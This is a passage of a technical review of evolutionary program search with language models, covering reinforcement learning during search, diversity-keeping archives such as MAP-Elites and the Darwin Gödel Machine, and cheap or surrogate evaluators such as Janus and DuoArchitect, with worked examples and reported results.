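FunSearch and AlphaEvolve leave the generator's weights unchanged throughout a search. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, added reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. At each step, their system draws 32 parent programs and asks the generator for 16 edits of each. The evaluator scores all 512 results. The system then compares each edit with the others made to the same parent:

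advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training changes the model's weights to make edits with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The new programs also enter the archive, so the same scores influence the search through both the weights and the archive.

ThetaEvolve gives graded rewards even to failures. A reply without an edit gets −0.4, one that leaves the program unchanged gets −0.3, a program that crashes or times out gets −0.2, and one that returns an invalid solution gets −0.1. ThetaEvolve also penalises any copy of a program already in the archive. Near a record, almost every real change lowers the score, so without this penalty the generator could learn to repeat the best program.

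Some problems have valid scores in a very narrow range, which makes the differences between them hard to learn from. ThetaEvolve can therefore stretch the range:

reward = 3 × ((s − L) / (U − L))^α

Here s is the score, and the user chooses the limits L and U and the exponent α. With L = 0.90, U = 0.96 and α = 1, two programs that score 0.94 and 0.95 receive rewards of 2.0 and 2.5. The gap between them was less than a hundredth of the gap between either program and a crash before the change, and is about a fifth of it afterward.

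Wang and colleagues tested two small models on up to four mathematical problems, with three seeds per setting. On packing 26 circles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged a total radius of 2.350 after 200 steps with training, compared with 2.099 after 600 steps without it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, both versions came close to the record and differed by only 0.00003. At equal numbers of steps, the trained runs had the better average in all seven combinations of model and problem, but the untrained runs overtook them in one combination when continued for longer.

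The training is sensitive to how the reward is shaped. On one problem in analysis, where lower values are better, the small model's best result without training was 1.612. Training with the settings that suited the larger model made this slightly worse, at 1.623, while training with gentler settings improved it to 1.605.

Rewarding only the form of the answer did not work. Wang and colleagues tried giving full reward to any properly formatted edit that changed the program, whatever its score. On the same problem, the average result was 1.678, about the same as the 1.677 without training, while training on the evaluator's scores improved the average to 1.641. This agrees with *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), which concludes that this kind of training is most reliable while the reward remains correlated with correctness. That correlation is less secure in some of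 the systems the survey covers, which have no evaluator and reward answers that agree with the majority.

### Rewarding the best result instead of the average

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, which makes sense for a model that people will use repeatedly. A search for a record needs only one excellent candidate. Suppose generator A always scores 0.8, while generator B scores 1.0 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. B's average is only 0.1, but the chance that it fails 50 times in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so its expected best score in 50 attempts is about 0.995. B's expected best score is higher than A's from 16 attempts onwards, and A can never beat a record of 0.9.

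Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, designed their system TTT-Discover around this difference. It trains the generator to maximise

J = log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over the generator's answers, and β sets how strongly the best answers dominate. Dividing J by β puts it on the same scale as the reward, which makes it easy to compare the two generators:

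| What the training maximises | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| average score | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| J/β with β = 5 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| J/β with β = 20 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| expected best of 50 | 0.8 | 0.995 |

As β increases, the objective moves from near the average towards the maximum. In this example, B overtakes A when β reaches about 11.5. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that a large β makes training unstable early in a run, while a small one gives too weak a signal later, when improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each parent by limiting how far the reweighting can shift the generator's behaviour. It also favours parents according to the score of their best child, whereas earlier methods of this type used the average score of their children.

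They tested these choices by searching for a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. Each setting had one run with a budget of 25,600 programs from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Starting point for each attempt | Best runtime (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| J with adjusted β | earlier candidates | 1,203 |
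| J with fixed β | earlier candidates | 1,484 |
| average reward | earlier candidates | 1,986 |
| no training | earlier candidates | 2,061 |
| J with adjusted β | from scratch | 5,274 |
| no training | from scratch | 5,352 |

Training on the average reward cut the runtime by about 4% compared with no training, and the full method cut it by 42%. When every attempt started from scratch, even the full objective produced almost no improvement. *CURIO* (2026), which adds an exploration signal to this kind of training, describes population search and learning as complementary, and the table supports that view. Each setting was run only once, so the small differences could be due to chance, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

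TTT-Discover also did slightly better than ThetaEvolve on two problems in analysis, with a similar 8-billion-parameter model and fewer samples. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because TTT-Discover also chose parents differently and let each program run for 600 seconds, compared with 350 seconds in ThetaEvolve.

Longer training does not always help. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), which also concerns kernels, results were best after one or two training steps and then got worse. The paper argues that training saturates quickly on tasks with frequent, informative rewards, and that this explains the contrast with TTT-Discover's 50 steps. But TTT-Discover's kernel task also gives every working program a graded reward. Other differences between the experiments may matter more. The shorter ones used standard reinforcement learning, did not reuse earlier candidates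 and generated 320 programs instead of 25,600.

### Rewarding candidates that are useful as parents

A mediocre candidate may still lead to a good one. Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026), in *From Search to Signal*, therefore base the generator's reward on a candidate's prospects as a parent. They call this search-value credit, and calculate it as

r = v × a × w

Here v is 1 if the candidate is valid, a is 1 if the archive keeps it, and w is an estimate of its chance of becoming a parent soon. The system draws most parents from the ten best programs, with probabilities proportional to 1/rank, so the first has a 34% chance in each of these draws and the tenth has a 3.4% chance. The system also sometimes selects parents because their written descriptions are unusual, so w is somewhat higher for such programs.

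In these searches, over 90% of the candidates kept in the archive had not beaten the best parent in their prompt. If candidates were rewarded only for beating that parent, these would receive no reward, even though the search might build on them later.

Yuan and colleagues compared six settings on four optimisation tasks, with seven seed runs each and 2,000 candidates per run. Search-value credit had the best average on three tasks. On the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of points), its average tour length was 6.193, about 0.5% shorter than with an untrained generator. On the fourth task, the untrained generator did best. The 95% intervals for the difference between search-value credit and a reward modelled on TTT-Discover's included zero on all four tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two rewards is better.

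Graded rewards matter for training as well as for deciding which candidates survive. When all the candidates in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the evaluator's scores. Yuan and colleagues recalculated the rewards for their travelling salesman runs with w fixed at 1, so that the reward depended only on whether the archive kept a valid candidate. Under this reward, 47% of the groups had no training signal, compared with 7% under the graded version.

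The choice of reward also changed how the generator behaved. The system's original reward compared each candidate with its best parent. On a fixed set of travelling salesman prompts, generators trained with this reward tied with the parent in 85% of their valid answers and beat it in 3% of all answers. Generators trained with search-value credit tied in 7% of valid answers and beat the parent in 9% of all answers. Those trained with the reward modelled on TTT-Discover's beat the parent more often, in 13% of all answers, but their searches ended with slightly longer tours on average.

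### Whether the training carries over to other problems

TTT-Discover does not attempt this. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a generator to solve one problem, at about $500 per run, and expect to train a new one for the next problem.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether training helps a fresh search on the same problem. They took three generators trained on the travelling salesman problem and ran new searches with an empty archive and no further training. All three searches ended with shorter tours than matching searches with the untrained model, by 0.002, 0.059 and 0.041. With only three pairs, the 95% interval for the average gain runs from −0.038 to 0.106.

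The evidence for transfer to different problems comes from ThetaEvolve, in which Wang and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on circle packing and tested it on other problems without further training. Its average results were clearly better than the original model's and often matched those of models trained on the new problems. This suggests that the model had learned something general about improving programs. But the test used a single trained version of one small model, and the new problems were closely related in form, since each asked the model to edit a Python program that builds a numerically scored mathematical object.

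## Archives that keep diverse candidates

A graded score ranks failures as well as successes, but it can rank them in the wrong order. A score is *deceptive* when the route to a better candidate passes through lower-scoring ones. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. Pulling the fingers apart looks like progress but only tightens the tube. To get free, one must first push them together, which looks like a setback. A search that keeps only its best candidate cannot follow such a route, because it discards the lower-scoring candidates.

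Lehman and Stanley built mazes in which the obvious score misleads the search. A small neural network steers a simulated robot for a fixed time, and the score is how close the robot ends up to the exit. Some dead ends run close to the exit, so a robot stuck in one scores well, and almost any change to the network that leads the robot back out lowers its score. Lehman and Stanley could have designed a better score for these mazes because they knew the way through. They argue that for more ambitious goals, it is much harder to know in advance which intermediate steps to reward.

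### Four ways to keep candidates

An archive gives the search other places to continue from. The main designs differ in how a low-scoring candidate can survive.

| Method | A candidate stays if | The user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k list | its score is among the k highest | k |
| Novelty search | it behaves differently enough from earlier candidates | a measure of difference and a threshold |
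| MAP-Elites | it has the best score in its cell of a grid | the features that define the grid |
| Islands | it does well within its own separate population | the number of islands and how they exchange programs |

A top-k list does little to protect a search against a deceptive score. Once the search finds one good program, slightly edited copies of it tend to score nearly as well and can soon fill the list.

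Novelty search goes to the other extreme and ignores the score when it chooses parents. Lehman and Stanley measure how unusual a candidate x is by its average distance from the k most similar candidates in the archive and the current population:

ρ(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

In the maze, the distance between two candidates could be the distance between their robots' stopping points. Suppose the maze is a single corridor and earlier robots stopped at 0, 1, 2 and 10 metres. With k = 2, a robot that stops at 5 metres has ρ = (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5, while one that stops at 1.5 metres has ρ = 0.5. Neither number depends on where the exit is. Candidates with a high ρ become parents, and those above a threshold enter the archive permanently, so the search does not reward returning to places it has already been. The algorithm checks whether a robot has reached the exit only to decide when to end the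 search.

Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search solved their mazes in significantly fewer evaluations than the same evolutionary algorithm guided by distance to the exit. On a second task, it produced controllers that made a simulated two-legged robot walk significantly further. They attribute this partly to the limited number of behaviors the tasks allow. There are endlessly many neural networks, but a robot can stop in a limited number of places in a maze, so once the search has tried all the dead ends, the only new places are beyond them.

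A generator can go on indefinitely writing programs that behave in new but useless ways. Mouret and Clune (2015) note in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that novelty search does not work well when the space of behaviours is very large. Unlike novelty search, their algorithm, MAP-Elites, uses the score, but it compares only candidates that resemble each other.

### MAP-Elites step by step

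The user first chooses one or more *behaviour descriptors*. These are measured features of a candidate, other than its score, that decide which candidates count as different. For a robot they might be height and weight, and for a program its length and running time. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Divide each descriptor into ranges. Every combination of ranges is one cell of a grid.
2. Generate some random candidates and place each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the highest score.
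3. Pick a filled cell at random and take its candidate as the parent.
4. Make a changed copy of the parent.
5. Measure the copy's descriptors and its score.
6. If the copy's cell is empty, or its occupant has a lower score, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the budget runs out.

In a system with a language model, the generator carries out step 4. The following invented example sorts programs by length and running time and adds five of them to an empty grid.

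| Program | Length | Running time | Score | Cell before | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | short | fast | 60 | empty | stored |
| B | long | slow | 80 | empty | stored |
| C | short | fast | 55 | A (60) | discarded |
| D | medium | medium | 40 | empty | stored |
| E, an edit of D | long | slow | 90 | B (80) | replaces B |

The grid then looks like this:

| | Fast | Medium | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
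| **Short** | A (60) | | |
| **Medium** | | D (40) | |
| **Long** | | | E (90) |

D has the lowest score of the five programs, but it stays because its cell was empty. A top-three list would have held B, A and C at that point and rejected D, so the search would not have produced E from D. Step 3 also chooses parents regardless of score, so D was as likely as B to be chosen. One drawback is that the grid discarded B, the second-best program, while keeping two weaker ones.

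Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that took eight pixels as input and classified whether the left and right halves both contained an object. A network's score was the share of the 256 possible patterns it classified correctly. The descriptors were its total connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. They compared MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, and a version of novelty search in which candidates also compete on score with their neighbours. Each method had 20 runs and the same number of evaluations. As expected from its design, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid, and with better networks. It also found the best single network, even though the ordinary algorithm optimised only for score.

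The ancestry of the networks suggests why. Most of the good ones had a parent in the same region of the grid, but the four lineages that Mouret and Clune traced back to the start often passed through many distant regions. A search confined to one region would have missed those intermediate steps. Mouret and Clune published these results as preliminary and planned to redo all the experiments. Their networks also changed by random mutation, whereas a language model can rewrite half a program in one edit, so it may sometimes skip the low-scoring candidates that a mutation would have to pass through.

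The grid works only when there are few descriptors. Two descriptors with three ranges each give 9 cells, but six descriptors with ten ranges each give a million. In a run of 5,000 programs, most would then be alone in their cells, so the archive would keep nearly all of them, good or bad. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, note that storing so many solutions is also impractical when the space is large.

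### Islands

An island model splits the candidates into separate populations that evolve side by side. A weaker approach can survive for a long time if it is the best on its island, since stronger programs elsewhere do not compete with it. The user does not have to define descriptors. But two islands can still arrive at the same idea, and every exchange between them makes this more likely. To keep the islands distinct, *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), an open-source system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, lets programs migrate occasionally but never moves an island's best one.

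FunSearch periodically empties the half of its islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a high-scoring program from a surviving island. This moves effort away from approaches that have stalled. The other islands continue undisturbed, so several approaches can still develop in parallel.

Within each island, FunSearch also groups programs by their separate scores on the test inputs. Suppose three programs build cap sets in three, four and five dimensions, with these sizes:

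| Program | 3 dimensions | 4 dimensions | 5 dimensions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 18 | 42 | 69 |
| Q | 9 | 18 | 42 | 69 |
| R | 8 | 20 | 41 | 69 |

Programs P, Q and R are equal by total size. FunSearch puts P and Q in one cluster and R in another, because R does better in four dimensions and worse in the other two. It chooses a program for the prompt by first picking a cluster, favouring high scores, and then picking a program from that cluster, favouring short ones. Fifty rewordings of P therefore don't get fifty times as many chances as R. The list of scores serves as a behaviour descriptor that requires no computation beyond the evaluation itself.

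AlphaEvolve's archive is inspired by both MAP-Elites and island models, according to Novikov and colleagues. They have not published the details, such as which descriptors define the cells or when islands exchange programs. Other researchers therefore can't reproduce the archive exactly or tell how much it contributes to AlphaEvolve's success.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests the value of an archive when candidates edit their own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are not feasible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then tests the result.

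Each candidate is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the code that gives it tools and organises its work. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the surrounding code evolves. The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive.
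2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks, starting with a small batch. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive, whatever its score.

This archive has no grid or islands, and it never removes an agent. Its variety depends on the rule for choosing parents. If α is the share of tasks an agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code, its weight is

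w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours agents with high scores and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solved 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. One that solved only 30% but has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. No agent's chance falls to zero unless it has a perfect score, in which case there is nothing left to improve.

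The main experiment used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects. Over 80 iterations, with one new agent in each, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The changes that led to the final agent included a tool for viewing selected lines of a file and a rule to try again when a proposed fix changed only tests. On Polyglot, a benchmark of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and rose less on the full benchmark.

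Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: parent is always the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive barely improved on its starting point, but it was severely handicapped because each working child replaced its parent even when the child scored lower. One bad edit therefore affected every later agent, whereas most ordinary searches would have gone back to the better version. The version in the second row could always return to its best agent, so comparing against it gives a fairer measure of what diverse parents contribute. They added about 10 points on SWE-bench by that comparison, and 27 when compared with the version without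 an archive.

The ancestry of the winning agent fits this interpretation. Two of its ancestors, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A search that always builds on the best agent would not have continued from either of them. But some drops may be measurement noise. Most agents attempted no more than 60 tasks, and for an agent that solves 40% of such tasks, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. If a drop was noise, the archive would instead have helped by keeping a good agent that scored low by chance.

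Repeating the experiment would show how much of the difference is chance, but each SWE-bench run of the full system takes about two weeks and costs about $22,000. Runs without an archive, and those in which the first agent writes every edit, cost about $10,000 each, so three runs of each of these three versions would cost about $126,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system on the cheaper Polyglot benchmark, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the version that always builds on the best agent varies by a similar amount, its 30.0% is too low to be explained by chance. No repeat runs support the corresponding gap on SWE-bench. All versions ran for the same number of iterations, but the full system cost more than twice as much as two of the others.

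ShinkaEvolve tested almost the same rule more cheaply. Lange and colleagues replaced the fixed midpoint of 0.5 with the island's median score, so that the rule adapts as the programs improve. On packing 26 circles in a square, they compared it with always editing the starting program and always editing the best one. Always editing the best program made the fastest early progress but soon levelled off, while the weighted rule kept improving and finished ahead. A search with a very small budget might therefore do better by always editing the best program.

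Some later systems use the archive for more than choosing parents by their individual scores. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes HGM, which judges a potential parent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. An agent that solved 4 of its own 10 tasks can still rank highly if it and its descendants together solved 60 of 100. The paper's own system also uses the archive as material for edits. When one agent fails a task that an agent from another line has solved, the failing agent receives both records and tries to adopt whatever made the difference. This works only if the archive contains agents with different weaknesses. The system raised the Polyglot score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. That gain comes from the whole system, including HGM's method of choosing parents, not just from comparing agents.

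### When the descriptors measure the wrong thing

Keeping different candidates helps only if they differ in ways that matter to the search. Suppose the grid in the earlier example had sorted programs by their number of comments and the average length of their variable names. Program D would have competed with whichever program shared its style, so it would have survived only by luck. Even if D had survived, the generator could have filled the other eight cells with restyled copies of B, leaving only two distinct ideas in the archive. Step 3 of MAP-Elites would then have chosen one of these copies as the parent eight times out of nine.

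*Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) calls a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new behaviour also tends to lead to higher scores. In a maze, the robot's final position is aligned because a robot that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the exit. A walking robot's number of legs is unaligned because adding legs doesn't generally make it walk better. In the paper's tests of several algorithms on increasingly difficult mazes, unaligned descriptors made the search harder, and on sufficiently deceptive mazes, searches using them could not find the best solutions. *An Extended Study Of Quality Diversity Algorithms* reports the same failure on a difficult maze.

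People often want descriptors that are not aligned with quality. An engineer may need good walking robots with two, four and six legs, even though sorting by number of legs does little to guide the search. Pugh and colleagues tried using several sets of descriptors at once, so that one can guide the search while another sorts the results. This partly overcame the difficulty, but the user must still know at least one descriptor that is aligned with quality. For a new mathematical problem, that may be as hard as knowing the right intermediate steps. FunSearch avoids the worst case because it clusters programs by their scores on the test inputs, which do not change when comments are added to a program.

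### Rejecting near-duplicates before the test

ShinkaEvolve only removes programs that are almost the same as earlier ones, without defining what variety is useful. A second model converts the editable part of each new program into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is similar for similar pieces of code. The system compares this embedding with those of the other programs on the island. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.95 on a scale where identical code scores 1, a language model judges whether the new program is meaningfully different. If it is not, the system discards it before the evaluator runs it.

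On circle packing, Lange and colleagues found that rejecting programs based on their embeddings alone was substantially better than accepting every program. Adding the language model's judgement helped only slightly more. ShinkaEvolve combined the filter with its rule for choosing parents and an adaptive choice among several language models, and it beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles after fewer than 150 programs.

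Similar code doesn't always behave similarly. Changing a single constant can turn a failing program into a record-breaking one, but an embedding filter alone would reject the new program because its text is almost identical. The language model's check can save such a program if it flags the change as important. A thorough rewrite of the same algorithm, on the other hand, may have different enough text to pass the filter.

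Even when a search removes copies, it may stay close to its starting programs. In another experiment, Lange and colleagues started ShinkaEvolve from strong programs that a different AI system had written for ten competitive programming problems. Over 50 generations, ShinkaEvolve improved the scores by about 2.3% on average, but the new programs often stayed close to the original algorithms. Lange and colleagues suggest that the search may have overfitted to its starting point.

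## Evaluating many candidates when each test is expensive

Discarding near-copies reduces the number of tests, and the computing time for tests often limits how far a search can go. AlphaEvolve's most demanding tests take 100 hours of computing per candidate. At that rate, testing 5,000 candidates would take 500,000 hours, or 57 years on a single machine.

Parallel computing can test many candidates at once or split each test across machines. The first raises the number of candidates tested per day, but no single result arrives sooner. Successive edits still have to wait for one another, because each builds on a parent that the system has already tested. If every test took 100 hours, a chain of 15 edits would take 1,500 hours, or about two months, however many other candidates the system tested meanwhile. Splitting each test across 100 machines would cut the chain to 15 hours. AlphaEvolve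 can split a test this way when it consists of independent parts, such as runs from different random starts.

Adding machines does not speed up every slow test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Janus* that a computer can confirm AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method in under a millisecond, whereas charging and discharging a battery cell 100 times takes about four days. The battery test cannot be split across machines because each cycle has to wait for the previous one.

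### Cheap tests first

An *evaluation cascade* is a sequence of tests of rising cost, in which a candidate must pass each to reach the next. Suppose 1,000 candidates each take a 1-second test, 10% pass, and the survivors take a 100-second test. The cheap stage costs 1,000 seconds and the expensive one 10,000, so the total is 11,000 seconds. Without the cheap stage it would be 100,000. In general, the average cost per candidate is

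c₁ + p c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two tests and p is the share of candidates that pass the cheap one.

The drawback is that the search loses any good candidate that fails the fast test. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 candidates are good and the fast test rejects 2 of them. The search could run the slow test on a random sample of the 900 rejects, but a sample of 20 would take another 2,000 seconds and have only about a 4% chance of including either of the two. Such samples can show that the fast test is badly wrong, but not that it occasionally rejects an exceptional candidate.

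The loss from screening candidates with a quick test depends on what the test leaves out. Checking that a program compiles rejects no good candidates, since a good program must compile. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (Kon, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a riskier case. A prefetcher is the part of a processor that predicts which data a program will need next and fetches it early. An AI system called ArchAgent v2 evolved prefetchers using simulations of a single processor core, and added simulations of four cores sharing a cache only in its final stage. Its design beat BertiGO, the winning human entry in a prefetching contest, on one core but was about 1.3% behind it on four. Kon and colleagues, who built a competing system, attribute the four-core result to the staged testing.

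The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests its coding agents in stages. Each new agent attempts 10 tasks from SWE-bench, and those that pass this stage attempt 50 more. Agents that solve over 40% and rank in the top two go on to 200 tasks in all. Testing 80 agents on 200 tasks each would take 16,000 attempts, compared with 4,800 if they all stopped at 60. A working agent that stops early still enters the archive, so the main drawback is a less precise score. For an agent that solves 40% of its tasks, going from 60 tasks to 200 would cut the standard error from about 6 percentage points to 3.5.

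### Why surrogate evaluators fail

People usually fit a surrogate evaluator to candidates they have already put through the expensive test, but the search then moves towards candidates unlike those it was fitted to. For example, suppose the true goal is Q(x) = 6x − x², and we fit a straight line to its values at x = 0, 1 and 2. The best-fitting line is S(x) = 4x + 1/3.

| x | True goal Q(x) | Surrogate S(x) | Used to fit the surrogate? |
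|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | yes |
| 1 | 5 | 4.3 | yes |
| 2 | 8 | 8.3 | yes |
| 3 | 9 | 12.3 | no |
| 6 | 0 | 24.3 | no |

The line is within 0.7 of every point used to fit it, but a search guided by it would pass the best value, at x = 3, and keep going.

Liu and colleagues demonstrate the same failure with a fluorescent protein whose variants other researchers had already measured. They fitted a surrogate to variants close to the natural protein and used it to guide a search, without updating it along the way. As the search moved away from those variants, the predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while the measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

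Refitting the surrogate as results come in helps only if there are enough results to learn from. Expensive tests provide few, and those come from wherever the search happened to look. Liu and colleagues argue that a language model's knowledge of the subject can make up for some of this. In one experiment, surrogates had to predict how many computers can send data at once before a network starts dropping packets. Each surrogate was fitted to 12 simulations and tested on eight new network settings. A formula written by a language model was off by an average of 0.5 steps on the scale of sender counts tested, compared with 2.125 steps for the best conventional statistical model. Losses jump once traffic exceeds capacity, and a language model with this knowledge can write the jump into the formula instead of having to infer it from 12 points.

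### Janus

Janus evolves surrogate evaluators alongside the candidates. A language model writes each surrogate as a Python program with adjustable parameters, which Janus fits to the results of the expensive test. When a new batch of results arrives, Janus refits the leading surrogates without having the language model rewrite them.

Janus uses surrogates only to choose which candidates get the expensive test. It keeps new candidates in a pool and favours those with high predicted scores, those whose predictions are uncertain and those that differ from earlier programs. A candidate can become a parent only after it passes the expensive test. Janus also regularly tests candidates that no surrogate has ranked, in case all the surrogates are wrong about the same kind of program.

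A surrogate needs to pick out the best candidates, but it can be inaccurate about the rest. Janus therefore rates each one by

F = λ_R (1 − R) + λ_N N + λ_ρ ρ

Here R measures how far the surrogate's top few picks fall short of the best program in the archive, N measures how well their order matches the true top few, and ρ measures how well the rankings agree across the whole archive. The weights λ are larger for the first two terms.

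A surrogate may also work well for one kind of program and badly for another. Janus groups similar programs and gives each surrogate a separate credit in each group:

credit = (1 − α) F + α g, with α = n / (n + κ)

Here n is the number of candidates in the group that the surrogate helped select and that have since been given the expensive test. The value of g is higher when more of these candidates were improvements and when the improvements were larger. The constant κ sets how quickly this record of test results outweighs F. With κ = 5, the record makes up half of the credit after 5 tests and 80% after 20.

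Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a search that had the same starting program and budget but no surrogates. They ran both on five design problems, with three seed runs each, and counted the expensive tests needed to reach 99% of the improvement that the search without surrogates had achieved by the end.

| Problem | Tests with Janus | Tests without surrogates | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of a battery | 32 | 82 | 61% |
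| Managing a network queue | 100 | 222 | 55% |
| Separating two wavelengths of light | 40 | 48 | 17% |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 3 | 15 | 80% |
| Restocking perishable goods | 5 | 29 | 83% |

The average saving is 59.1%, though the two largest percentages come from problems that needed few tests anyway. Janus also had the better final result on all five problems. A conventional surrogate, which predicted scores from the similarity of programs' code, did worse than no surrogate on four of the five.

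Janus was also tested with parts removed on two of the problems. When the surrogates did not evolve, the final improvement fell from 6.0% to 5.2% on the network problem and from 656% to 430% on the optical one. Using one surrogate at a time instead of several reduced the improvements to 5.1% and 341%. The averages for the optical problem are uncertain, since the full system's results had a standard deviation of about 120 points.

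Janus used 1.8 to 4.5 times as many language-model tokens per expensive test as the search without surrogates, so it is worth using only when the test costs much more than the extra tokens. It also needs a capable model. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash on the battery problem, Janus's improvement, averaged over the budget, was lower than that of the search without surrogates, although its final result was better.

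The expensive test was a simulation in all five problems, although Liu and colleagues call it "real". The battery test simulates 30 charging cycles at each of three temperatures and then uses a formula to predict the battery's lifetime, so the score that Janus's surrogates predict depends partly on the formula's estimate.

### DuoDiscover and DuoArchitect

DuoDiscover, a framework from October 2026, has AI agents search for an objective and a quick way to measure it, together with the candidates. It targeted software that is fairly quick to test. Kon and colleagues adapted it into DuoArchitect, for prefetchers, which take over a day to test fully. One agent directs the others and sets the objectives, such as how much weight to give four-core performance. Each of the other agents edits a prefetcher design and writes its own measures for screening it.

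The main run lasted about 13 days and used three stages, all of them simulations.

| Stage | What it runs | Time per design | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | whatever the agent chooses | 1 second to 34 minutes | about 19,800 |
| Search set | 131 recorded programs and 14–15 four-program mixes | 2–3.6 hours | 1,521 |
| Official test | 610 recorded programs and 483 mixes | 25–28.5 hours | 22 |

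One official test uses about 3,000 core-hours, where a core-hour is one processor core working for an hour. The 22 tests took about 66,000, whereas testing every design this way would have taken 59 million. Designs survive based on their results on the search set, and the agents never receive the official scores.

A simulation takes less compute if it runs fewer programs or runs each for a shorter time. Kon and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight published prefetchers, which form 28 pairs. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Shortening the runs gave τ = 0.857, or 26 pairs in the right order. Using fewer programs gave τ = 0.50, or 21 pairs, and changed which prefetcher ranked first. They therefore kept all 131 programs in the search set and shortened the runs.

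The agents could reduce their yardsticks in both ways. Whenever an agent submitted a design to the search set, the system also recorded whether the agent's yardstick ranked that design correctly against others.

| Programs in the yardstick | Speed relative to the search set | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 56 (the template supplied) | 3 times faster | 19 of 22 (86%) |
| 16–20 | 26 times faster | 55 of 71 (77%) |
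| 7–15 | 65 times faster | 142 of 250 (57%) |
| 6 or fewer | 59 times faster | 67 of 135 (50%) |

Poor yardsticks can hurt the run by rejecting good designs. Kon and colleagues argue that they cannot, because the search set makes the final selection, but that selection only protects against bad designs that pass. The table covers only submitted designs, so it cannot show how many of the roughly 18,000 designs that the agents never submitted were good.

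Some evaluations measured how much a change could help before anyone designed it. One agent altered its copy of the simulator so that looking up memory addresses took no time, and programs from Google's servers ran 7–19% faster. Further simulations showed that keeping the lookup tables in the second-level cache gave part of this speedup, while keeping them in the larger third-level cache gave almost none. The agent then built a mechanism for the second-level cache, which improved the search score by 1.24%.

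The final design made the simulated processor 9.2% faster than the contest's baseline, compared with 3.9% for ArchAgent v2 and 3.5% for BertiGO. Kon and colleagues also compared an earlier DuoArchitect run with three agents that worked alone, using the same language model for 15 days. DuoArchitect reached 6.3%, and the three agents reached 4.4%, 3.1% and 2.0%. This comparison tests the value of coordinating many agents, not of yardsticks, and includes only one coordinated run.

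### MEMENTO

*MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) generates an evaluator for a different reason, to give its search more detailed feedback. Its candidates are programs that control a robot through long tasks, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a robot arm. Success alone gives the search little guidance, because a program that fails at the last move counts the same as one that fails at the first. The generated evaluator turns a recording of the robot's behaviour into a score from 0 to 1 and a set of more detailed measurements. It does not reduce the number of tests, since every candidate still has to run in the simulator.

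MEMENTO creates the evaluator before the search for control programs begins:

1. It runs the starting program several times and stores the recordings and the success rate.
2. A language model writes a group of evaluators, and each one scores the same recordings.
3. Several language-model judgements compare the evaluators, their outputs and the success rate, and the majority vote picks a winner.
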